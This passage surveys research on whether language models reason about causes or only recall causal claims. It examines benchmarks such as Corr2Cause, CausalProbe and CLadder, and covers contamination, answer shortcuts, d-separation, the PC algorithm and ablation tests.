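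The models they tested weren't even good at reciting published graphs. On five small ones, GPT-4's average F1 score ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses arrows or adds false ones. A sixth graph concerns a burglar alarm, an earthquake and two people, John and Mary, who may telephone. GPT-4 reasonably replied that it had no information about John or Mary, and the team left that graph out of GPT-4's scores.

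Success with invented variables counts against step 5. Zečević and colleagues described short causal chains using made-up words such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and asked whether one thing caused another. No training text could contain the answers. GPT-4 got all six of these questions right and missed two of the nine that included real concepts, such as melting poles. After seeing a few worked examples, it got all 15 right. Even if the model had learned the general rule that causes chain together, applying that rule to a new case is reasoning, though very easy reasoning. Six questions about chains of three things don't show that a model can do anything harder.

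Step 2 no longer describes how people use these systems. Zečević and colleagues wrote that models could not process physical measurements, but models can now analyse datasets by writing code. In tasks such as ACED, they also choose experiments and see the results. The theorem does not rule out drawing causal conclusions from experimental data.

The theorem also does not support step 5, because it applies only to data without further assumptions, and by step 3, text supplies some of those assumptions. An epidemiologist also gets many assumptions from reading.

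Recalled knowledge is useful even if the conjecture is true. An analyst can't get the hospital's causal graph from its records, so it helps if a model correctly recalls that severity affects both treatment and recovery. Zečević and colleagues agree that models could provide a starting point for causal analysis. But a recalled fact may not apply to the case at hand, as happened when models tested on EconCausal copied the sign of an effect from one study to another.

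### Counting causal claims in the training text

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, tested more directly the idea that models parrot causal claims from their training text. They used OLMo and BLOOM, whose training texts are public, and counted how often each causal claim appeared in them. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, while "lung cancer causes smoking" appeared 99 times. On average, correct claims were 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

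OLMo and BLOOM both tended to do better on claims that appeared more often. With questions grouped by frequency, the correlation between frequency and accuracy on causal graphs was 0.85 for OLMo and 0.40 for BLOOM. These are correlations between group averages, which usually look stronger than correlations across individual questions.

Obvious causal relations may be both mentioned more often and easier to work out, so the mentions might not be what makes the model answer correctly. To test the effect of mentions directly, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between nonexistent things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each claim into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. When they added reversed or negated versions of the claims, the model became less confident in the originals.

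So repetition can produce correct causal answers, at least in a small model from 2024. The experiment doesn't show that repetition is the only source of correct answers, as the parrot conjecture requires.

Another of their experiments suggests that models do more than look up causal claims. The team described situations that made a causal relation more or less likely to hold. For "rain causes flooding", an unfavourable situation would be light rain in a city with good drains. A model that only looked up the claim would give the same answer whatever the situation. On one set of relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" 69% of the time without a description, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one.

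### What a sound benchmark would need

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that models could solve many by retrieving knowledge. They used a classification from *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bauer and colleagues, 2023), which separates identifying causes from existing knowledge, discovering new knowledge from data, and estimating the consequences of actions. Zhang and colleagues thought that the models of the time could answer questions from existing knowledge like a combination of domain experts, but were not yet satisfactory at discovering new knowledge or at high-stakes decisions that require precision.

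Yang and colleagues give the example of asking what will happen if you forget your umbrella on a sunny morning and it rains in the afternoon. A model can answer this without reasoning because its training data contains so many stories about umbrellas. People may also answer from memory, but they could answer a similar question about a fictional world.

On some benchmarks, a model can use even cruder methods, such as choosing the option worded most like the question or assuming that the earlier event in a story caused the later one. In one cited study, performance fell when researchers replaced "cats" with the less precise "pets" in questions about the animals' food. A few of the datasets don't seem to concern causality. One states that "Ed remained to be convinced" and asks whether Ed was convinced.

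They propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

- **Causal:** it asks about interventions or counterfactuals, using causal language.
- **Open-ended:** the model isn't limited to a fixed list of options.
- **Scalable:** the testers can add more factors while keeping the same causal structure, to see how performance changes.
- **Non-retrievable:** the setting is fictional or uninformative, so the model can't look up the answer.

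Yang and colleagues describe these features as desirable rather than necessary, and some have drawbacks. Open-ended answers, for example, are hard to score by exact matching. Yang and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that score explanations by how many words they share with a reference answer, since two explanations can make the same causal point in different words. CLadder, which they considered perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark available, uses yes-or-no answers.

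The requirement that answers be non-retrievable is what rules out a lookup table, so it is essential if a score is supposed to be evidence of reasoning. It would be a strange requirement for a hospital choosing a medical assistant, because the hospital wants the assistant to know about real diseases.

### Questions from newer texts

Another way to prevent retrieval is to write questions about events that happened after the model's training data ended. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024 this way in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. Level 1 is retrieving causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the text it is given, and level 2 is deducing causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to the model. They argue that current models can do only level 1.

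Their argument is partly theoretical. Language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, but sentences often put the effect before the cause, as in "The school closed because of the rain." Training on word prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will understand causes, though it doesn't rule it out. Chi and colleagues accept that a model may learn the right relation by seeing it expressed in many ways.

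The benchmark is built from BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January 1 and April 29, 2024. The training data of the four models tested ended in August 2023 or earlier, before any of these articles appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, each with a background passage. The hard version includes false cause-effect pairs invented to mislead the models. The table compares the models' accuracy on this benchmark with their accuracy on older benchmarks and on CausalNet, a recent set of questions generated by ChatGPT.

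| Benchmark | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 23 points lower on the easy version of CausalProbe than on COPA, and 30 points lower on the hard version. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the texts being newer, but age doesn't explain the other score differences. COPA and e-CARE are both old, yet Claude's scores on them differ by 13 points. CausalNet is newer than e-CARE, and three of the four models did better on it. The easy and hard versions of CausalProbe use the same articles, so the gap of six or seven points for three models must come from the way GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote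 the questions.

A new article can also describe an old causal relation. For example, an article about a storm in January 2024 might report that it brought down power lines, as many earlier storms had. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have read about similar events.

Chi and colleagues also ran a statistical check for memorised text, which assumes that a model will give very low probabilities to few of the words in text it has seen. By this measure, the two LLaMA models were more likely to have seen the CausalProbe texts than COPA, although the paper draws the opposite conclusion from the numbers. The publication dates are much better evidence that the articles were new.

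A fairer test would use questions of the same kind about events before and after the end of training. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Romanou and colleagues that comes closer to this. In that study, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between events after January 2022 than on those between earlier ones. This supports the view that familiarity helps, but it doesn't show how much of the drop on CausalProbe comes from familiarity. CausalProbe's articles are also no longer new to models trained since 2024.

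### Famous graphs and new ones

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, argue for replacing the published causal graphs that researchers have used for decades. They tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised these graphs. In one test they gave the model only a graph's name and asked for its variables, and in another they gave it the name and variables and asked for the arrows. The table shows the F1 scores.

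| Graph | Variables, from the name | Arrows, from the name and variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Four newer graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Getting every arrow in a causal graph right doesn't prove that a model memorised the graph, since it could work out from general knowledge that smoking causes cancer and not the reverse. Naming the graph's variables is stronger evidence of memorisation, because nobody could deduce from the word "Earthquake" that a graph includes telephone calls from John and Mary. GPT-4 had been unable to say anything about John and Mary when Zečević and colleagues asked about them, so a model's recall of a graph may depend on whether the question mentions the graph's name.

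The four newer graphs come from studies of Alzheimer's disease, COVID-19 (two graphs) and bus delays in Sweden. Srivastava and colleagues used versions of the models trained before these studies appeared. The best method that relied on a language model alone has a published score of 0.93 on Asia, but it scored 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph, 0.60 on the smaller COVID graph, 0.31 on the bus graph and 0.05 on the larger COVID graph, which has 63 variables.

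Memorisation probably explains some of that gap, but the new graphs are also harder and more open to dispute. Five experts worked on the Alzheimer's graph, and an arrow needed the support of only two, so a model could agree with the majority and be marked wrong. Srivastava and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained after the graphs were published, and it scored about the same as the earlier models. They suggest that the graphs appear too rarely in the training text to be memorised, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that repetition matters. Srivastava and colleagues still recommend making new benchmarks from each year's research.

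They also propose combining data with what models recall. They gave a language model's suggested graph to the PC algorithm, a statistical method that starts by linking all the variables and then removes links that the data don't support. The combined method kept every link the language model had suggested, along with its direction where possible.

| Graph | Best data-only method | Best language model alone | Best combined method |
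|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, smaller | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Swedish buses | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, larger | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On the three smaller graphs, the combination beat both of its components. This is good evidence that a model's causal knowledge can be useful to an analyst whether or not the model reasons. However, the combination may perform worse on real data. Where the original data were unavailable, the team generated artificial data from the experts' graph, so the data agreed with the gold answer by design. No method worked on the larger COVID graph.

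*DMCD* (2026), a later system that also combines a language model with statistical tests, was tested for memorisation. One of its datasets describes a chemical plant, and the published graph labels the variables only X₁, X₂ and so on. The test removed the descriptions of the variables, which a model that had memorised the graph should not have needed. The paper concludes that the system relied on the descriptions and had not memorised the graph. But without the descriptions, the model couldn't use its general knowledge of chemical plants either, so the test doesn't show whether it remembered how such plants work or worked out the arrows by reasoning.

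## Deducing causes from stated correlations

Models cannot answer Corr2Cause questions by recalling facts about the world. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the variables A, B, C and so on, state which of them correlate and which are independent, and ask whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. Under the benchmark's assumptions, it follows that A directly causes C. A pattern of correlations and independences among three or more variables can sometimes determine the direction of causation, even though a single correlation between two variables doesn't imply causation.

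### How the generator finds the answers

The generator builds the questions from causal graphs. It first lists every graph of two to six variables that has no loops, counting graphs of the same shape only once, which gives 6,325 graphs.

For each graph, it then works out which variables would be independent, using a rule called d-separation. Take two variables and trace every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The two are independent if every path is blocked, and one blocking variable is enough to block a path. Whether a variable in the middle of a path blocks it depends on the arrows around it:

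| Path from A to C | If B is left alone | If B is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | Open | Blocked |
| Fork: A ← B → C | Open | Blocked |
| Collider: A → B ← C | Blocked | Open |

Holding an effect of a collider fixed also opens the path. The earlier hospital example included all three structures in the table. Fever was the middle of a chain, severity was the middle of a fork, and clinic attendance was a collider.

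The chain and the fork have the same entries in the table, so A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all produce the same pattern of correlations, and observing more patients would not distinguish them. Graphs like these form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. The 6,325 graphs fall into 2,376 classes.

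For each class, the generator writes a premise that lists the correlations and independences. It then generates six claims about every pair of variables: direct causation in each direction, indirect causation in each direction, a common cause, and a common effect. A claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the class. The dataset has 207,972 items, of which 1,162 form the test set.

The opening example has only one graph in its class. A and B are independent, so no arrow links them, but each is linked to C. Those two links can be directed in four ways. Three of them put C in the middle of a chain or a fork, which would make A and B correlate. Only A → C ← B keeps them independent, so "A directly causes C" is valid.

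Now suppose that A, B and C all correlate, but A and C are independent once B is held fixed. The links are A–B and B–C. B can't be a collider, since A and C would then be independent without holding anything fixed. That leaves the two chains and the fork. A directly causes B in one of these graphs, and B directly causes A in the other two, so both claims are invalid, meaning that the premise doesn't establish them, though either could still be true.

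With two variables, no claim is valid. With three, only 3 of the 90 claims are valid, and all three come from the opening example: A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect. The share rises to 18.9% with six variables, because larger graphs have more colliders, which reveal the direction of the arrows.

### What the answers assume

Each premise describes a "closed system", which rules out hidden variables. If a hidden variable H could cause both A and C, the opening example would also fit A ← H → C ← B, in which A has no effect on C, and the valid claim would become invalid.

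Jin and colleagues also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so. Faithfulness fails if two effects cancel out. For example, running burns energy but also makes people eat more. If the two effects on weight were equal and opposite, running and weight would be uncorrelated, and anyone using the method would conclude that no arrow connects them.

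The standard premise specifies a closed system but doesn't mention faithfulness, so a very careful reader could object that even "A directly causes C" doesn't strictly follow. This is a small fault in the wording, because researchers routinely assume faithfulness when they infer graphs from data. But anyone applying the method to a real hospital would have to defend both assumptions, and a model can get full marks on Corr2Cause without considering whether they hold.

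### Why accuracy misleads

Only about 15% of the claims in the original test were valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would get 84.8% right. GPT-4 got 64.6%. To avoid rewarding blanket refusals, researchers report F1, which combines two other measures:

- Precision is the share of the claims the model calls valid that really are valid.
- Recall is the share of the valid claims that the model calls valid.

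F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average is close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart. A model that never answers "valid" has a recall of zero, and by convention an F1 of zero.

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9% and a recall of 47.7%, for an F1 of 29.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. In a thousand such claims, about 152 would be valid. GPT-4 would label about 347 as valid, and about 73 of those would be.

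Jin and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which has an F1 of 20.4. Calling every inference valid is a stricter baseline, with an F1 of 26.4. GPT-3 Curie, one of the 17 models they tested, called everything valid, and GPT-4 scored less than three points higher. The best score, 33.4, went to BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Training on the answers

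Further training raised scores on Corr2Cause, but they fell sharply when Jin and colleagues changed the wording or the variable names. RoBERTa-Large MNLI reached an F1 of 94.7 after training on Corr2Cause items. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the causal claims without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y. GPT2-Large did worse on the renamed items, dropping from 94.3 to 32.0.

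The choice of letters makes no difference to d-separation, so these models can't have been relying on it alone. They might have used the order of the letters as a shortcut. The generator draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, and a valid claim must hold in the graph it drew. Unless the letters were shuffled afterwards, "A directly causes C" could be valid but "C directly causes A" never could. Reversing the alphabet would reverse this pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because after the renaming RoBERTa still had an F1 of about 75 on claims that one variable directly causes another, and its worst results were on indirect causes.

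The score of 94.7 may also have been too high to begin with. The original dataset contained duplicates because "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" produced the same sentence, so some test questions could have appeared in the training set. Jin and colleagues later removed the duplicates, but the published scores come from the earlier version.

### Splitting the problem into steps

Later work got much better results without training on the items. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, had Qwen3-32B write out a graph of the stated correlations before judging the claim. The model then found almost twice as many of the valid claims, and its F1 rose from 32.7 to 48.3. Its accuracy stayed at about 78%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

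The graph in that experiment had no arrows, so the model still had to work out the directions. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, supplied a method for this too, the PC algorithm. It has three steps, followed by a check of the claim:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove a link if the premise states that the two are independent, whether or not anything is held fixed.
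2. Look for two unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If the neighbour wasn't among the variables held fixed to make them independent, it is a collider, so point both arrows at it.
3. Direct any other link if pointing it the other way would create a new collider or a loop. These are called Meek's rules.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that fits the result.

Suppose we add a variable D to the opening example. D correlates with A, B and C, but is independent of A and of B once C is held fixed. Step 1 leaves the links A–C, B–C and C–D. Step 2 gives A → C ← B, as before. In step 3, an arrow from D to C would make C a collider of A and D. C isn't one, because A and D are independent when C is held fixed. The arrow must run from C to D, so "C directly causes D" is valid.

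Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave the models these instructions in two ways. One was a single prompt that named all four steps. The other used a separate prompt for each step, and a program passed each result to the next prompt. The table compares the scores from both methods with the earlier scores.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 15.2 | 100.0 | 26.4 |
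| GPT-4, asked directly | 20.9 | 47.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked directly | 31.6 | 33.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, writing a graph first | 38.2 | 65.6 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one PC prompt | 53.3 | 81.8 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one PC prompt | 70.2 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four PC prompts | 73.4 | 87.7 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four PC prompts | 90.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 |

With four prompts, o3-mini found the links perfectly and the colliders almost perfectly. Its F1 was 0.95 after Meek's rules and 0.84 on the final claims. Some of the drop to 0.84 may come from a difference in definitions. Jin and colleagues count any common effect of two variables as a collider, whereas Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also require that the two causes have no link between them. A model using the narrower definition would reject some valid claims.

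They also compared DeepSeek-R1-70B, which writes out long reasoning, with Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model it was built from. On about 100 premises where Llama had made mistakes with the links, the reasoning model made none. One statement of independence is enough to remove a link, but Llama often failed to remove it unless the premise gave several. The reasoning model checked each pair of variables repeatedly. The comparison favors the reasoning model because the premises were chosen from Llama's failures, but it shows that the mistakes were avoidable.

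Long reasoning can still go wrong at a single step. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reproduces part of a model's 47,000-character answer to a five-variable item. The answer treats A as a collider on the path B → E ← A – D, so that holding A fixed would open the path. The collider is actually E, and holding A fixed blocks the path. The answer then rules out a link between A and D, and its final conclusion is wrong. The PC algorithm would have avoided this error because it removes a link only when the two variables are independent according to the premise. The CPDAGs in the title are the graphs the algorithm produces after step 3, with arrows where the direction is the same in every member of the class and plain lines where it differs.

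### What it means to follow the algorithm

The o3-mini result is good evidence against the idea that language models only repeat causal claims they have read. The model had to apply general rules to a particular list of independences and keep track of what followed. That is deductive reasoning even though someone else supplied the rules, just as it is when a student applies a method from a textbook.

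The result is much weaker evidence that the model would have thought of the method itself. Both of Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's approaches name the PC algorithm and list its steps in the prompt, so even the score of 66 doesn't show how o3-mini would do if given only the question. Dividing up the problem may not account for the whole improvement from 66 to 84, because the four prompts also used nearly three times as much text, about 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per item instead of 4,000, and the program asked again whenever an answer was in the wrong format. A fairer comparison would let the single prompt use as much text.

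Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report results only for the standard test set, so it is unclear whether these scores would hold up under the changes that made RoBERTa fail. Models that haven't trained on the items have less opportunity to learn their quirks, but Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, so the models tested here may have seen it. Jin and colleagues recommend the benchmark only for models that haven't seen it.

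In practice, current models can write an ordinary program that carries out the algorithm without mistakes, so they don't need to work through it in words.

### Newer scores, and reasons for caution

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports the highest recent score. GLM-5.1 had an F1 of 34.2 when asked directly and 93.2 as part of a larger system, in which it proposes several graphs and then answers questions such as "Does B change if we set A?" A separate program chooses the questions and uses the answers to update the probability of each graph.

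It's hard to see why this should work so well, because the system searches for one true graph, while the benchmark tests what all the possible graphs have in common. In our second example, with two chains and a fork, the premise doesn't determine whether setting A would change B. If the language model guessed "yes", the system could settle on A → B → C and accept "A directly causes B", which is invalid under the benchmark.

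There are other reasons not to compare the 93.2 with o3-mini's 83.8. Roy and Parbhoo describe a test set of 7,524 items, rather than the standard 1,162, and they average F1 over the six types of claim. They also report two different accuracies, 97.1% and 94.1%, for what seems to be the same result.

The paper also introduces a harder version with 7 to 24 variables, and reports an accuracy of 83% to 86% for GLM-5.1 within the paper's system. But every claim in this version is invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would score 100%.

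Roy and Parbhoo also offer a proof that ordinary training can't solve the problem. The proof shows that a certain kind of scoring rule must give nearly the same score to two nearly identical inputs. It is unclear whether the proof applies to a language model that writes thousands of words before answering, and o3-mini's results suggest that it doesn't, at least for small graphs. Their main illustration is mistaken in saying that a chain and a fork require opposite answers. The two are Markov equivalent, so they share a premise and every claim about them has a single gold answer.

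*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) removes the need to discover the graph. The language model receives a complete structural causal model written as computer code, with up to ten main variables, and must work out the result of an intervention or a counterfactual. GPT-5.5 answered 44.7% of questions correctly when the variables had nonsense names and 60.9% when they were medical. An answer counts as correct only if every requested variable is right. The two sets also contain different causal models, so the gap can't be attributed to the names alone.

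Training helped here in a way it hadn't on Corr2Cause. After training on nonsense systems, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 14.7% to 39.2% on new ones. Its score on the medical systems, which it had never trained on, also rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, so at least some of what it learned didn't depend on the names.

### Checking the parts against the whole

Corr2Cause scores each claim separately, so a model could label both "A directly causes C" and "C directly causes A" valid and still get credit for one of them. GPT-3 Curie, which labeled every claim valid, must have done this often. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük et al., 2025) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

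Their test uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that the effect would happen with the cause and wouldn't happen without it. In World A of the hospital example, 20% of severe patients recover only with treatment, so this probability is 20% for them.

In some graphs, this probability for a whole chain is the product of the probabilities for its parts. Suppose X affects Y only through C. If X makes the difference to C in 80% of cases, and C makes the difference to Y in 50%, then X makes the difference to Y in 40%. The rule holds only if there are no hidden common causes and a cause never prevents its effect. If a model gives 80% and 50% for the parts but 70% for the whole, we can tell that its answers are inconsistent without knowing the true values.

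The test is a puzzle about a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven sweets, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least seven, and so on through a group of friends to Yasmin. The language model answers yes-or-no questions about who is happy, first as things stand and then supposing, for example, that Xinyu is happy however many sweets she gets. Maasch and colleagues calculate the probabilities from these answers, so the model doesn't have to do the multiplication. They made 1,000 estimates of each quantity and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% of the true value.

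Of the seven models Maasch and colleagues tested, only o1 was both correct and consistent. After showing GPT-4o two worked examples, they asked it to estimate the effect along each part of the chain from Xinyu to Yasmin. The product of these estimates was correct more than 95% of the time on average. But when they asked for Xinyu's effect on Yasmin directly, none of GPT-4o's estimates was correct. Sometimes it left out one of the people who influence someone's happiness.

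An average score over all the questions would have hidden this. Testing GPT-4o only on short chains would have wrongly suggested that it was reliable on longer ones. The demonstration used a single puzzle and models from 2024 or earlier, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is now. The project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* offers a generator, CCR.GB, that produces new tasks on all three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder.

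A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. If it estimated 40% instead of 80% for the first part of the chain, and 20% instead of 40% for the whole, the multiplication would still work. But an inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, even when there is no gold answer to compare it with. The check can therefore be used on questions about real patients, provided that the graph is right.

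## How a model can pass without causal reasoning: the case of CLadder

If the longest option on a multiple-choice exam is usually the right one, a student who notices this can pass without knowing the subject. Causal benchmarks can contain similar shortcuts. Language models mostly learn shortcuts from examples, so they are more likely to use them when their training data is contaminated. Contamination includes training on other items from the same source as well as on the benchmark itself.

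Clarke and colleagues argue that using a program to generate new items for every test prevents only one kind of contamination, the memorising of individual items. The generator fills the same templates and draws its numbers in the same way each time, so a model that has seen thousands of old items can learn which patterns go with which answers and use them to answer new items.

Clarke and colleagues use the example of CLadder, which was released in 2023 as a generator with 41,748 ready-made items. More than 380 papers have cited it, over 20 other evaluations have used its data, and people have copied the items into many public repositories. Outsiders can't check whether a company's model was trained on them, but it is likely. Clarke and colleagues also cite the paper on another benchmark, CausalARC, which reports that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

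### The ten kinds of question

A CLadder item gives some background, describes a causal graph in words, usually lists some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question. Clarke and colleagues ran the generator to make a new test set of 9,866 different items, with up to 1,200 of each type. The examples in the table are simplified illustrations, and most are set in the hospital from the opening section.

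| Question type | Example of what it asks | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Do most patients recover? | 1,200 |
| Correlation | Are treated patients more likely to recover? | 1,200 |
| Explaining away | Among patients at the follow-up clinic, are the treated ones less likely to be ill? | 1,200 |
| Collider bias | Looks and talent are correlated among film stars. Does that mean looks affect talent? | 432 |
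| Back-door adjustment | Should we compare patients case by case, according to severity, or all together? | 74 |
| Average treatment effect | Would treating everybody raise the recovery rate? | 1,200 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Would the treated patients have been less likely to recover without it? | 1,200 |
| Natural direct effect | Does the treatment help in some way other than by reducing fever? | 1,200 |
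| Natural indirect effect | Does the treatment help by reducing fever? | 1,200 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Given fixed rules and no role for chance, would this patient have recovered if untreated? | 960 |

Marginal and correlation questions are on the association rung of Pearl's ladder, questions about average treatment effects and back-door adjustment are on the intervention rung, and the last three types in the table are on the counterfactual rung.

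Three types have fewer than 1,200 items because the generator ran out of distinct questions. With these settings it could write only 74 back-door questions, so a "new" one may well already be published. For these types, running the generator again offers little protection even against memorisation.

### Comparing two numbers

Many of the items about average treatment effects give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether treatment would make the outcome more likely. Clarke and colleagues found that a very simple rule gets almost all of these items right. Under this rule, the answer is yes if the second probability is larger than the first, and the opposite if the question asks about a decrease. Some items contain as many as seven probabilities, but the rule uses only the first two. A very similar rule works for the effect of treatment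 on the treated.

The rule fails on the hospital's patients. Among untreated patients, 70% recovered, compared with 58% of treated patients, so the rule implies that treatment lowers the recovery rate. Adjusting for severity showed that treatment raises the rate by 15 percentage points. If an item listed the rates for mild cases first (80% untreated, 90% treated), the rule would give the right answer, but only because treatment happens to have an effect in the same direction among mild cases as it does overall. Since the rule works so well on CLadder, reversals like the hospital's must be rare among its items.

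This shortcut is the common mistake of treating an association as an effect, made on items where it rarely leads to a wrong answer. A model can make this mistake without having seen CLadder. Clarke and colleagues tested four open-weight models that had probably had little or no exposure to the benchmark. The largest, OLMo-3.1-32B, got 97.3% of the average treatment effect items right, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, got 87.6%. On marginal questions, which ask only about the overall probability of something, the same two models scored 54.5% and 47.8%.

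### Patterns in the generator's code

Clarke and colleagues also read the generator's code and found three more ways to predict answers.

The answer to a collider item depends only on how the question is worded. It is always "no" when the question asks whether one thing affects the other, and always "yes" when it asks whether one thing does *not* affect the other. The generator never uses the correlation shown in the item to work out the answer. These answers are correct, because neither of the two causes in CLadder's collider graphs affects the other. But there are no contrasting items in which the effect is real, so a model that has learned to deny every effect will get full marks, just like a model that understands colliders.

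Another pattern is that, in the "easy" version of the published data, the causal effects in the 37 stories with ordinary nouns have consistent directions. A model that recognises the story can therefore often answer without looking at the numbers. The "hard" version reverses the directions. GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to depend on this pattern. With its reasoning setting on, so that it works through a problem before answering, it scored 94.2% on the easy version, 94.5% on the hard version and 94.7% on the newly generated items. If it had relied on recognising stories, it should have done badly on either the easy or the hard version, unless it could tell them apart. The similar score on new items is also some evidence that it hadn't memorised the old ones.

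The remaining pattern occurs in graphs where X and Y have a common effect and no other connection. X cannot affect Y there, so the answer to a question about X's effect on Y does not depend on the numbers. Clarke and colleagues count this as a shortcut too, but that seems wrong, because working out from the graph that X cannot affect Y is causal reasoning. A good analyst would do it before looking at any numbers.

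### What simple models can learn

To test how well a model could answer using only such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the first probability is larger than the second. The inputs for each item included its length, the number of probabilities, the values of the first, second and last probabilities, the products of these values, and whether phrases such as "not", "overall" or "case by case" appeared. The forest did not receive the text itself or the graph.

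The forest got 86.8% of the items right. The team trained it on nine-tenths of the items, tested it on the remaining tenth and repeated this until every item had been tested. A second forest scored 76.2% using the probabilities and a numerical summary of the text from BERT, an older language model.

Some of this information is less superficial than it looks. Products of probabilities appear in many correct formulas, including the back-door adjustment formula, so a forest that uses them may be approximating part of the right calculation. But it can tell a confounder from a collider only through whatever wording happens to go with each.

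The team also trained the four open-weight models on published CLadder items and tested them on the new ones. Before training, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After training on 2,000 items with answers, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000, all four scored above 94%. The training rewarded only the final answer.

Clarke and colleagues point out that all four models improved at about the same rate, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. They would expect a larger model to learn causal reasoning faster, so they take the similar rates as a sign that the models were learning superficial patterns. This is plausible, since it would be surprising if a very small model had learned causal inference from 16,000 one-word answers. But the trained models also beat the forest by at least seven points, so they must have learned something that the forest's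 features don't capture.

A model can therefore score 87% on CLadder without causal reasoning, and a few thousand examples are enough to come close to that score. This does not show how GPT-5.5 reached 94.7%, because a model may use causal reasoning even when an easier method exists.

### Removing parts of the question

Clarke and colleagues ran ablations on five frontier models, removing part of each item to see what changed. Removing the background, the graph or both lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, even though the probabilities generally don't determine the effect of an action without the graph. The team therefore concluded that the models were unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

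Suppose one of these shortened items gives a recovery rate of 40% without a treatment and 60% with it, and a careful person must answer yes or no to whether treating people would raise the rate. Nothing in the item suggests a confounder, so the sensible answer is yes, and on CLadder this is nearly always the answer the generator calculated. Given the full item, the same person would use the graph and reach the same answer.

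The ablation therefore shows that most CLadder items can be answered without the graph. This is a serious fault in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the graph when they have it. A test of whether they do would need pairs of items in which changing the graph changes the answer.

In a more extreme version of the experiment, the team removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues had expected it to fall to 50%, because the questions no longer gave enough information to calculate the answer.

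That expectation is too strict when only one number is missing. Suppose we know that 90% of treated patients recover, but not how many untreated patients do. The missing figure is probably lower than 90%, so "the treatment helps" is a good guess. If the two figures were independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, someone who saw only one could correctly guess which was larger 75% of the time.

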